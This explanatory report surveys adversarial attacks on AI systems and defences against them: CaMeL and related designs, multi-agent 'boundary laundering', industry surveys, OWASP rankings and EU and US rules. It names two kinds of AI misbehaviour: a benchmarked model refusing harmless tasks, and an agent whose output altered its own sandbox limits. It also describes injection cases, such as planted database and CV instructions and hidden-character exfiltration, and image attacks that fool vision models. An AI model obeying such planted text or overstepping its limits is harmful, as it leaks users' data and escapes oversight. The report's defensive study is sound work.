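| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable to prompt injection, even though none of the benchmark's attacks succeeded against it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that these attacks may be too weak, and cite a large public competition in which people found successful injections against every leading model tested. Fable 5's low attack success rate may partly reflect general caution, as it often refused harmless tasks in this benchmark. The low rate for Flash Lite, the weakest of the five models, may have more to do with incompetence, because a model that fails at most ordinary tasks will probably fail at many of the attacker's too.

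Even a 1.5% success rate would be a problem for an assistant that reads email from anyone. If each attempt had an independent 1.5% chance of success, an attacker who sent 46 emails would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, and emails cost almost nothing to send.

Stronger models also lose less performance when CaMeL restricts them. On AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about industrial equipment, applying CaMeL to each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points. Most failures happened because the planning model had to write its program before seeing any data. Sometimes a result showed that the task needed a step the program didn't include. In other cases, an agent returned data for the wrong dates and the program continued anyway.

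### Agents that instruct other agents

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database, another sent notifications, and a coordinator gave both their instructions. All three used CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, but someone had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

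The coordinator's planning model never received the planted text, but the coordinator's program pasted the summary containing it into a request to the notification agent. That agent treats anything from the coordinator as its user's request, so its own planning model followed the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the data to the outsider.

The researchers call this boundary laundering, and every attack that got past CaMeL in their benchmark worked this way. They also proved that any hierarchy of two or more such agents that reads untrusted data has this weakness, provided the agents are flexible enough to pass results to one another.

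Their remedy resembles a parameterised query. One agent sends another a fixed instruction and puts any outside data in a separate channel, which the receiving agent's planning model can't read. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against this version. It lowered the share of tasks completed on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

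### Agents that operate a screen

Planning ahead is much harder for an agent that uses a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write branches for whatever might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. Its programs contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. For some smaller open models, the detailed plans improved results.

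Rules are also hard to write for these agents. A rule about sending email can refer to the recipient, but a click at a given point on the screen could log in, delete a file or open a malicious site. Foerster and colleagues therefore left such rules out. They found that false content on the screen could still steer an agent into a branch that the planner had written for a different situation. The attacker can't add a branch, but may find a useful one among 40.

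### Simpler limits

Many products don't need a design as elaborate as CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs, including Willison's two-model split and CaMeL's use of a program. Three of the simpler ones restrict what the model reads or when it chooses its actions.

| Design | How it works | What the agent loses | What an attacker can still do |
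|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Requests that the designer didn't foresee | Very little, because outside text never reaches the model |
| Plan, then execute | The model chooses its actions before reading outside text | The ability to change course after seeing a result | Alter the content of a planned action, such as the body of an email |
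| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that don't divide neatly by document | Get the answer about their own document changed |

Map-reduce would suit the recruiter whose model scores CVs. If a separate model reads each CV and can return only a number, a hidden sentence can raise its author's score but can't affect another candidate's score or make the system send an email. However, the recruiter can no longer ask the model to compare two candidates directly.

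Another of the six designs deals with users who try to manipulate an agent. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to give a huge discount. The system can turn the request into a database search, then delete the customer's message before the model writes a reply from the search results. This removes the instruction about the discount, but it also makes the reply less tailored to what the customer wrote.

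Developers can also limit what an agent can reach or change. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, recommends giving each agent only the tools it needs, making files read-only, blocking outbound network connections by default and using a fresh temporary workspace for each session. These are standard security measures, and they work even if the attacker has complete control of the model. They can hinder a coding agent, though. With read-only files, it can suggest a fix but not make it, and without a network connection, it can't download the software libraries a project needs.

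Willison has proposed a rough test for when these limits matter most. He calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally the "lethal trifecta", because together they let an injection steal the data. The test doesn't cover every kind of harm, since an injection can make an agent delete its owner's files without any external communication.

Meta's "Rule of Two" is similar but also covers deletion. Unless a person approves the agent's actions, the rule allows it at most two of three abilities in a session: processing untrusted input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. An email assistant that can read messages but not send, delete or change anything would comply, but its owner would have to send every reply.

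Browser agents tend to have all three properties, since they read any page while their users are logged in elsewhere. Browsers normally enforce a same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's data, but an agent that can see both sites may carry data between them. Researchers at the University of Washington tested seven browser agents in early 2026. In four of them, an injection on one page could expose another site's data, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026).

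### What these designs don't stop

False information is the hardest problem, because the agent can follow its plan perfectly and still do what the attacker wants. If a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss, a planted calendar entry can't change the recipient, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that it could change what the email says. Similarly, an agent told to pay an invoice as written may pay a forged one. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers regard such cases as outside their threat model. That seems fair, since a human assistant with the same instructions might pay the forged invoice too.

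A planning model can also write a plan that removes the protection. In one banking task, the agent had to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With CaMeL's rules turned off, the planning model sometimes wrote a program that ran whichever tool the file named, so anyone who could edit the file could control the agent.

Rules help only if someone writes them well. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that letting an assistant email anyone in the user's company without asking would keep data inside the company, but that an attacker could still make the assistant ask a colleague to approve something dangerous or ignore a security alert. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he is "deeply nervous" about anything that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

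The software that enforces the rules can have faults too. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can lose track of where data came from when a program inserts an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, as programs routinely do, because the result then counts as trusted. They also found a subtler leak. CaMeL marks a value as secret if a step that depends on a secret changes it, but not if the step leaves it unchanged, which can reveal just as much. For example, if a program lowers a flag only when a bank balance is small, a flag that stays up shows that the balance is large.

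Programmers can fix faults like these. The interpreter that runs Randori comes with computer-checked proofs that rule out this class of leak, except for data explicitly approved in a plan.

When no rule settles a case, the system usually asks the user, and users get tired of being asked. CaMeL's designers acknowledge this, and Willison warns that people who see constant requests for approval may start approving everything. Even careful users can miss an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a reply with stolen data hidden in invisible characters, which would look normal to anyone checking it before it was sent. Asking only about rare, consequential actions would probably help, but someone would have to decide which actions qualify.

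### Is prompt injection a solved problem?

Even the people who build these defences say prompt injection isn't solved. Willison quotes the CaMeL paper as saying that such attacks "are not fully solved". In its March 2026 guidance on agents, OpenAI likewise plans for some attacks to succeed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who include researchers at Google and IBM, think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models. They recommend building agents for narrower jobs.

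Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) who works for Pillar Security, took a similar view at a conference in June 2026. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports that Fogel called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem because models cannot reliably enforce different privileges for different parts of their input. He said the lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two help limit damage but are not complete defences.

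Fogel also questioned some of the simpler limits. In some attacks, he said, a list of approved commands made the attacker's job easier because it already included every command the attacker needed. In others, the agent's output changed the boundaries of its sandbox. The article gives no figures for how often either failure happens. In principle, developers can avoid both by approving commands together with their permitted targets and by keeping the sandbox's settings where the agent can't edit them.

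A system can enforce a boundary that its model can't, even though Fogel is right about the models. How much this helps depends on the job. If a banking assistant can pay only people its owner has paid before, no email can make it pay a stranger. But an agent that is supposed to read any website and do whatever seems sensible can't be limited to a short list of permitted actions.

For agents of that kind, Fogel recommends monitoring that works as fast as the agent, automatic ways to stop it, and login credentials that expire quickly. David C also advises logging failed actions, since an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failures may expose the attacker. These measures depend on companies knowing what their agents are doing, but Fogel says that "most organizations are deploying agents faster than they can govern them".

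## How common are these attacks in practice, and how do practitioners see them?

Nobody has a reliable count of adversarial attacks on AI systems in everyday use. Public records contain few attacks, and few surveyed practitioners could describe one. But many companies weren't looking for attacks, and the main surveys date from 2023 or earlier, before AI agents were common.

### What companies knew about attacks

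In an early Microsoft study, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed a developer and whoever was responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28.) Only five of the 28 claimed a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning.

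The interviewers also asked which attack would hurt the organisation most. Ten chose data poisoning and two chose adversarial examples. One security analyst was more worried about malware and targeted phishing emails, and said attacks on models looked "futuristic".

The paper doesn't explain how the team found these organisations. Ten of them were cybersecurity companies, 22 worked in fields where security matters a lot, and none were startups. A more typical group of companies would probably have been even less prepared.

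Two years later, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever got around their AI systems (*Machine Learning Security in Industry*, 2022). Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but most of their descriptions had little to do with adversarial attacks. Six described data breaches, four described ordinary security problems (such as intruders using a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency), and nine were too vague to classify.

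The other five described attacks on a model. Two were poisoning attacks, and two involved self-driving cars that misread images, though the respondents doubted that anyone had caused this on purpose. Only the fifth was a fairly clear adversarial attack, by job seekers who spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances.

Grosse's team recruited most respondents through direct messages in online communities, including one for users of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for testing models against attacks. Nine people declined to take part because they knew too little or thought the topic irrelevant to them. Both facts suggest that the respondents knew more about attacks than most practitioners and would have been more likely to notice one.

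The survey also asked about an invented threat, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the finished model. Respondents rated it significantly less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern. Surveys like this are therefore better evidence of what practitioners have heard of than of how much danger they face.

### Why few companies had defences

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, looked for the reasons behind this lack of protection. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers recruited on the freelancing site Upwork. The job advert didn't mention security, so it shouldn't have attracted only people who already cared about it. Nearly half had never heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had ever put a defence in place.

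Often nobody was responsible for protecting the model. Data scientists expected the security team to do it, but several had no contact with that team. One data scientist in banking said the two groups lived in "two different sets of worlds". Kumar's team had similarly found that some organisations that rented machine-learning services expected the provider to make them robust, and that many security analysts assumed popular software such as TensorFlow already resisted attacks.

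Mink's interviewees, by contrast, wanted such software to include defences. None of them knew of a defence they could simply install. Some had tried to apply research papers at work and found the results hard to reproduce.

Misunderstandings also left systems exposed. One interviewee, whose company let customers query its models over the internet, thought an attacker would have to break into the company's internal systems to use adversarial examples, but query access can be enough.

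Some of the reluctance was reasonable. Several interviewees said they couldn't accept a defence that made a model less accurate, especially in finance, where errors cost money. Adversarial training is worthwhile only where attacks are common or very damaging, so a company that has never seen an attack has little reason to accept the lost accuracy. It has much less excuse for not checking whether attacks are happening, and none of the 21 reported monitoring their models for attacks.

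### Do researchers give attackers too much access?

Many practitioners dismiss attacks because they think outsiders can't reach their models. In Grosse's 2022 survey, practitioners who didn't worry about adversarial examples most often said that attackers couldn't access the inputs. The team's next survey, *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, examined how often this is true. Between April and July 2023, 271 practitioners described what outsiders could see of one of their systems and do with it.

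Only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders access to both the model and its inputs, which a white-box attack needs. A black-box attack was possible against the systems of 34.6%. The researchers compared respondents' answers with 11 published black-box attacks on classifiers and concluded that academic work is often "too generous with the attacker", partly because published attacks use so many queries.

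| Queries an outsider may send | Share of respondents | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

Most of the attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, and hardly any respondents set their limit in that range. But an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows 100,000, so it could reach at least 24% of the respondents' systems. The more reassuring finding is that more than a third of respondents allowed no queries at all.

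Many of the systems also differed from those researchers usually attack. More than half of the respondents worked with fewer than about 1,000 input values per example, far fewer than a photograph has. An attacker can therefore combine fewer small changes, although each change may be harder to spot in a table of figures than in a picture.

The team recruited unpaid volunteers through Slack groups, LinkedIn, Twitter and personal contacts. It estimates a margin of error of about 6%, but that would be right only for a random sample. Respondents could also report only the kinds of access they knew about. A practitioner can know about the access and still misjudge the risk, as Mink's interviewee with the exposed model did.

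### What has changed since 2023

A newer study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, February 2026), adds less than its date suggests. It surveyed 12 professionals, whom the team recruited through posters at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a message board for its university's alumni, so some of the answers may be about as old as those in the previous survey.

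Kakkad and colleagues found that people with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on AI, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. That fits the earlier interviews, but 12 people are too few to establish it. The team also ran six statistical tests without adjusting for how many it ran. With a standard adjustment, neither the result for security education nor the one for security work would be statistically significant.

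In the academic half of the study, the researchers built two hacking puzzles in which students at Carnegie Mellon University had to poison a model's training data, and found that the puzzles raised interest in the subject. Such puzzles might help with the lack of training that Mink's interviewees described, though defending a product takes much more than an interest in attacks.

The surveys don't fully capture how AI systems have changed. The 2023 survey, for example, left out people who only used products such as ChatGPT. Many companies now build on a language model that another company runs, and a public chatbot accepts text from anyone. Customers can now more reasonably expect the supplier to provide protection, because the largest developers run classifiers and monitor accounts. But the supplier can't decide which files a customer's agent may open or whom it may pay, so someone at the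 customer's company still has to be responsible for those decisions.

### Real attacks are often simple

The best-known incidents required little or no mathematics. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to be abusive within 24 hours by sending it abusive messages. This was data poisoning, and anyone with an account could take part. Mink and colleagues also cite attackers who got past facial recognition at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, to impersonate customers. That was an adversarial attack for financial gain, and it shows that some systems are worth attacking even if most aren't.

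The most detailed test of whether sophisticated attacks are worth the effort is a military study by the American research organisation RAND, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022). It considered an enemy trying to hide a valuable vehicle from AI systems that search aerial video, radar images and intercepted signals.

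The team designed colourful patches to stop three models from detecting vehicles, using full knowledge of each model. When they added the patches to images digitally, detection fell almost to zero. They then attached printed patches to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. The patches disrupted detection at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Military aircraft observe from much further away, and Zhang and colleagues estimated that an enemy might need patches the size of football fields.

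They add that even a patch that worked in 99% of video frames would let the AI identify a moving vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. This estimate treats each frame as an independent chance of detection, but neighbouring frames look almost the same. A patch that fools one will probably fool the next, so the real gaps between detections could be longer.

Enemies also have simpler options. Someone with a suitable transmitter can put false information into a radar image that fools people as well as AI, so there is little point in an attack that fools only the AI. In simulation, placing a cheap metal reflector on a vehicle lowered a radar model's detection score from 57% to 32%. Retraining the model on images with reflectors brought the score back to 56%.

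The study gives two main reasons why such attacks are impractical: the difficulty of getting the pattern to the camera and the knowledge an attacker needs. The first is much better supported. Getting the pattern to the camera was clearly difficult, but the researchers' own experiment suggests that the attacker's knowledge matters less. On CIFAR-10 photographs, an attack with full knowledge cut a small network's accuracy from 73% to 8%, and an attacker with neither the network's design nor its training data still cut it to 18%.

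Other reviews also find that attackers have easier methods available. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a report on testing AI for the US Air Force, says strong cyber defence is the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) says ordinary cyberattacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical ones if the attacker has network access. Most public chatbot users don't have that access, but they can still send the chatbot any image.

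### Old attacks on new models

Someone who uploads a picture controls its exact pixel values, so they don't face the obstacle that defeated RAND's patches. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026), researchers at ETH Zurich used this control to attack vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They needed only PGD, the standard many-step attack, and a 2016 technique for transferring attacks from one model to another.

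The attack alters one image so that a model interprets it as a second image, while people still see the first. The researchers used several public versions of CLIP, a model that converts pictures into lists of numbers that represent their content. They changed the first image slightly until its numbers resembled those of the second, then sent it to a commercial model whose internals they didn't know. This often worked, presumably because different models represent pictures in similar ways.

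The team usually limited the change to 8/255 per pixel value. The table shows three of its tests.

| The attacker's aim | Models tested | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pass one celebrity off as another | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Grok 4.2 | 22% to 54% |
| Have a cartoon made from a forbidden nude image | Image generators from Google, OpenAI and xAI | 70% to 100% |
| Have a photograph of a real historical event called fake | Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% to 100% |

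The paper's headline range of 22% to 100% comes from the first two tests, which had no models in common. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 weren't in the celebrity test because they refuse to identify people. The four models in that test failed to recognise the real person in 84% to 96% of cases, so hiding someone's identity was much easier than replacing it with a chosen one.

Some of the errors could be dangerous. The researchers altered a picture of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, so that models would mistake it for a pregnancy supplement. Five of six models said every time that the product was safe to take during pregnancy. The researchers made the change four times as large as usual because models can often read the text on a packet, which makes them harder to fool.

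These results are strong evidence that such attacks are possible, and they address part of the complaint that research is unrealistic. The 2023 survey had called for more work on attackers who can submit inputs but know nothing about the model, and the Zurich team attacked under nearly those conditions. The results don't show how often anyone carries out such attacks. The researchers also chose the images by hand, some tests used only a few images, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models.

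An almost invisible change to a picture is also useful only when the attacker needs people to see the original while the model misinterprets it, for example when readers ask a chatbot whether a news photograph is real. Anyone who just wants to spread a false picture can make one with an image generator.

Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, shows how better protection can push attackers towards more sophisticated methods. In late 2025, users prompted it to make millions of sexual deepfakes, mostly of women. X then tightened its filters for edited pictures of women, and the Zurich team got round them with an altered image. Attackers have little reason to use sophisticated methods while simple ones work, so their past behaviour doesn't reliably predict what they will do once a company has blocked the simple ones.

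### Why prompt injection tops OWASP's list

Practitioners now worry most about prompt injection. In August 2026 it ranked first for the third time in a row in the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of security risks for products built on language models. OWASP (2026) says hundreds of AI security experts contributed to the new edition.

For the first time, OWASP also used incident records. It collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and could classify 6,639 of them, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by Invicti, which sells security testing. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

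The practitioners' vote and the incident data differed sharply on prompt injection. Coker (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that it wouldn't have made the top ten on incident numbers alone. Practitioners ranked misinformation, meaning false output that people or programs act on, near the bottom, although it was near the top in the incident data. The vote and the data were closer on excessive agency, which means giving a model more power than it needs. Both showed it had become a bigger problem, and it rose from sixth place to third.

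OWASP explains the low count by saying that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. This may be true of some companies, but the incident data can't show it, because a low count could equally mean that few people attempt prompt injection. No count could lower the ranking if a high one would prove that the risk is serious and a low one proves that defences are working. The adaptive tests described earlier also make it hard to believe that good filters explain most of the gap, although limits on what agents can do may explain some of it.

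The vote has its own bias, because people who volunteer for a security project are likely to know a lot about attacks, and Grosse's 2022 survey found that people who knew more were more worried. Their worry may be justified, since they understand how hard it is to separate instructions from data. But their votes reflect informed concern about what attacks could happen, not how often they do.

### What a low count can and cannot show

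A count of public incidents leaves out every attack that nobody noticed or published. If companies notice one successful injection in 50 and publish one in ten of those, 20 public cases would represent 10,000 successful injections. Nobody knows the real proportions, but Mink's interviews suggest that companies may notice very few attacks.

The way people record incidents can also hide injections. If planted text makes an agent reveal private data, the person filing the report may call it a data leak. Vulnerability databases mainly list flaws in products, and an entry may cover a flaw that attackers have used thousands of times or one that only a researcher has tested.

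The low number of reported cases is still some evidence that injections don't regularly cause large losses. Companies tend to notice missing money and deleted files, so if such losses were regular, more cases would probably have come to light. A low count is much weaker evidence about attacks that leave no obvious damage, such as one that moves a CV up a recruiter's list or makes the summary of an email misleading.

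A company's record of no attacks is also almost no help in predicting what will happen to a new product that is open to the public. More than a third of respondents in the 2023 survey did not let outsiders send any queries, which protected their systems from adversarial examples whether or not the models were robust. A company loses that protection when it connects a similar model to the public internet.

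Better evidence would have to include failed attacks and the number of systems at risk. A company could plant harmless test injections in its own agents' inputs and see how many its staff detect. If the staff detected only two out of 40, a month without reported attacks would be weak evidence that none had occurred.

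## What do laws and standards require, and can it be met?

European law will require companies to protect high-risk AI systems against adversarial attacks, but only to an "appropriate" level. The United States relies mainly on voluntary guidance. Neither requires proof that attacks will fail, so a careful company can probably meet both. It is harder to tell whether a company has done so, because nobody has settled how much resistance is appropriate or how to measure it.

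### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts CVs, AI in robot-assisted surgery and safety components in transport as examples. The recruiter's model that scores CVs would therefore probably count as high-risk.

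Under the fifth paragraph of Article 15, a high-risk system "shall be resilient" against unauthorised outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to change what it does, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, needs measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. The listed attacks include data poisoning and adversarial examples, which the article describes as inputs designed to cause a mistake. That broad description fits a hidden sentence in a CV as well as an invisible change to a photograph.

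Several qualifications soften the duty. A system's level of cybersecurity must be "appropriate", and its technical protections must suit the circumstances and the risks. Providers need measures against adversarial examples only "where appropriate", so a company whose model takes no input from outsiders could reasonably argue that it needs none.

Some vagueness was unavoidable. If "resilient" meant that no small change to an image could cause an error, nobody could legally sell a high-risk image classifier. The most robust ImageNet model described earlier fails on 38% of photographs when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 4/255.

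*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. The word "robustness" can cause confusion because machine-learning researchers use it for resistance to attack, while Article 15 uses it for resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies and covers attacks under cybersecurity. Under the article, the Commission must encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". Because that provision doesn't name cybersecurity, officials could choose whether to read it as including tests against adversarial examples.

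It is also unclear who counts as an unauthorised third party. A job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV probably does. A recruiter who jailbreaks the company's own screening tool is an authorised user, so Article 15 may not cover that attack.

These requirements do not apply yet. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the dates lawmakers set when they amended the Act that year. The rules for a list of sensitive uses, including recruitment, apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into products that EU law already regulates apply from 2 August 2028.

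Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and only give the EU more time. Raposo objects that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict. For adversarial attacks, the more immediate problem is that a company can't tell from the Act how much protection is required.

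### The unfinished cybersecurity standard

A harmonised standard is supposed to supply that detail. Once the EU lists the standard in its Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following it complies with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The people who write the standard will therefore largely decide what "appropriate" means in practice.

The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. The Parliament's researchers report that the first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026 and that the rest are still in development.

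The cybersecurity standard, CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), is one of those still in draft. DIN (2026), the German standards body, took public comments on it until 15 July. A catalogue entry lists publication for 12 January 2027, less than 11 months before the first high-risk rules apply.

The draft follows Article 15 closely. For each type of attack, it groups measures by whether they prevent, detect, respond to, resolve or control it. It also has clauses on choosing relevant attacks, designing tests, stating what the attacker is assumed to know and setting acceptance criteria. These clauses are promising because a test result means little without a threat model.

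The draft defines an adversarial example more narrowly than the Act does, as an input with a small change. A video cropped by a pirate wouldn't fit that definition. The narrower definition probably leaves no gap, because the draft also covers "model evasion", which includes any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. The draft also defines prompt injection, which Article 15 doesn't name.

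The drafters write that nobody can eliminate all the risks and that the standard doesn't guarantee protection against all possible attacks. They also recognise that some techniques aren't mature or available for every system. If a company can't reasonably use a technique, it may choose another measure and justify the choice in its technical documentation.

This flexibility makes the standard achievable. For example, a company could explain that adversarial training would make its product too inaccurate, so it has instead limited who can submit inputs. That would often be a good decision. But a company that just wanted to avoid the expense could write much the same explanation, and the reader would need to know enough to tell the difference. The drafters say they provide objective criteria for judging whether a measure is adequate, but a criterion for one defence doesn't help much when the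 company has chosen another.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the usual final vote if the earlier round of national comments had a positive outcome. The committee would then address those comments in the next version. So even if a commenter had pointed out that a testing clause allowed weak attacks, companies might work under that clause for some time before the committee corrected it.

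In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how the standards bodies work, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). If the standard defines what the law requires, people outside the committee have good reason to ask who argued for which test.

### The code for general-purpose models

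A different part of the Act covers large language models. It has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Article 55 requires developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to carry out and document adversarial testing.

A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) commits developers who sign to deciding in advance what level of risk is acceptable and to maintaining appropriate safeguards throughout a model's life. Those safeguards should take into account how the developer releases the model and withstand pressure such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning. A developer that publishes a model's weights therefore can't rely on a filter that users can remove.

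The code sets no maximum attack success rate. Signatories accept that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The requirement therefore rises as safeguards improve. For example, Grok 4.5's safeguards might have been ordinary in 2024, but after FAR.AI's comparison it would be hard to call them state of the art, because rivals had made jailbreaks far more expensive to find.

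A relative standard like this avoids requiring something nobody can do. But if every developer's safeguards were poor, every developer could still comply. The commitment to set a level of acceptable risk is meant to prevent this, though each developer sets the level for its own models.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects leading developers to test and secure their models. But the chapter applies only to developers of the models, not to companies that build products on them, so it wouldn't cover a school that sets up a tutoring chatbot using someone else's model. Signing the code also carries less legal weight than following a harmonised standard, because it gives no presumption of compliance. The Commission hadn't requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

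### American guidance and state law

The main American text on adversarial attacks is the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, and companies don't have to follow it. The taxonomy sorts attacks by the kind of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and it describes defences for each type. A company can use it to check for threats it has overlooked, but not to show that a defence is good enough.

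When NIST announced an earlier edition of its guidelines, it acknowledged that existing defences were "incomplete at best". Nextgov's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025) reports that when the 2025 edition came out, Vassilev told reporters there were theoretical limits on how strong current techniques could be.

NIST also warns that systems optimised for accuracy tend to be less robust and less fair. It calls this an "open research problem" and says organisations may have to choose which property matters most for their purpose, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations*. In slides for a 2025 talk, Vassilev went further and said it is impossible to maximise accuracy and adversarial robustness at the same time.

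That is true of the methods companies can use today, but the results from Yang's team suggest it is too strong as a general claim. The practical advice still holds, and it exposes a difficulty in Article 15, which requires the same system to have appropriate levels of accuracy and cybersecurity. A provider that gives up three points of accuracy for more resistance to attack has to justify both levels.

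NIST has since started to turn its general advice into specific controls. In August 2025 it proposed "overlays" that adapt its existing catalogue of security controls to AI, including separate ones for single agents and for several agents working together. This approach suits prompt injection better than testing the model alone would, because many useful protections, such as limited permissions, are ordinary security controls.

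Binding duties have come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, follow what they have published and report serious safety incidents. It doesn't set a required level of jailbreak resistance, so a developer that promised little could comply fairly easily, though the public could see how little it had promised.

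Some American policy writers think guidance is enough. Fatima wrote *Safeguarding AI*, a primer, for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government. The primer recommends secure design, NIST's voluntary risk framework and help for start-ups, and warns against hindering innovation through "excessive precaution". It argues in part that white-box attacks are unrealistic, since outsiders rarely get full access to a commercial model. But attackers can download open-weight models, and the Zurich researchers fooled commercial models with images they had prepared on public ones.

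### What could a provider show an auditor?

Suppose a company sells software that monitors video from road tunnels and closes a lane when it detects a stopped car. The software is a safety component in road traffic, so Article 15 would probably apply. An auditor asks for evidence that the software resists adversarial examples.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, providers of most systems on the high-risk list assess their own compliance. The "auditor" might therefore be the company's own staff, a customer, or a national authority that asks for the file after something goes wrong.

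The company might begin with **robust accuracy**, say 62% under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255. That would match the best published results on ImageNet. But a better attack could lower the figure, and the test images may look nothing like a tunnel at night. The auditor would have to decide whether 62% is appropriate with no guidance from Article 15.

The figure may also apply to the wrong attacker. An attacker would need access to the video feed to change every pixel by a tiny amount. With that access, they could replace the feed with a recording of an empty tunnel, which no image classifier could detect from the picture alone. An attacker without that access would have to put a printed pattern on a car, which the 4/255 budget doesn't cover.

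With a **certificate**, an auditor wouldn't have to worry about better attacks within its radius. The smoothed ImageNet model described earlier had 34.6% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 1. For a photograph 224 pixels wide, this covers changes of up to about 0.66/255 to every pixel value. The auditor would have proof that such tiny changes can't alter the answer on about a third of the test images, but the proof wouldn't cover printed patterns.

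An **adaptive test** can check directly whether printed patterns fool the software. Suppose an outside firm that knows how the software works tries 500 times to hide a stopped car from it, and every attempt fails. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the firm could be 95% confident that the success rate was below 0.6%. At a rate of 0.6%, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would still expect six successes.

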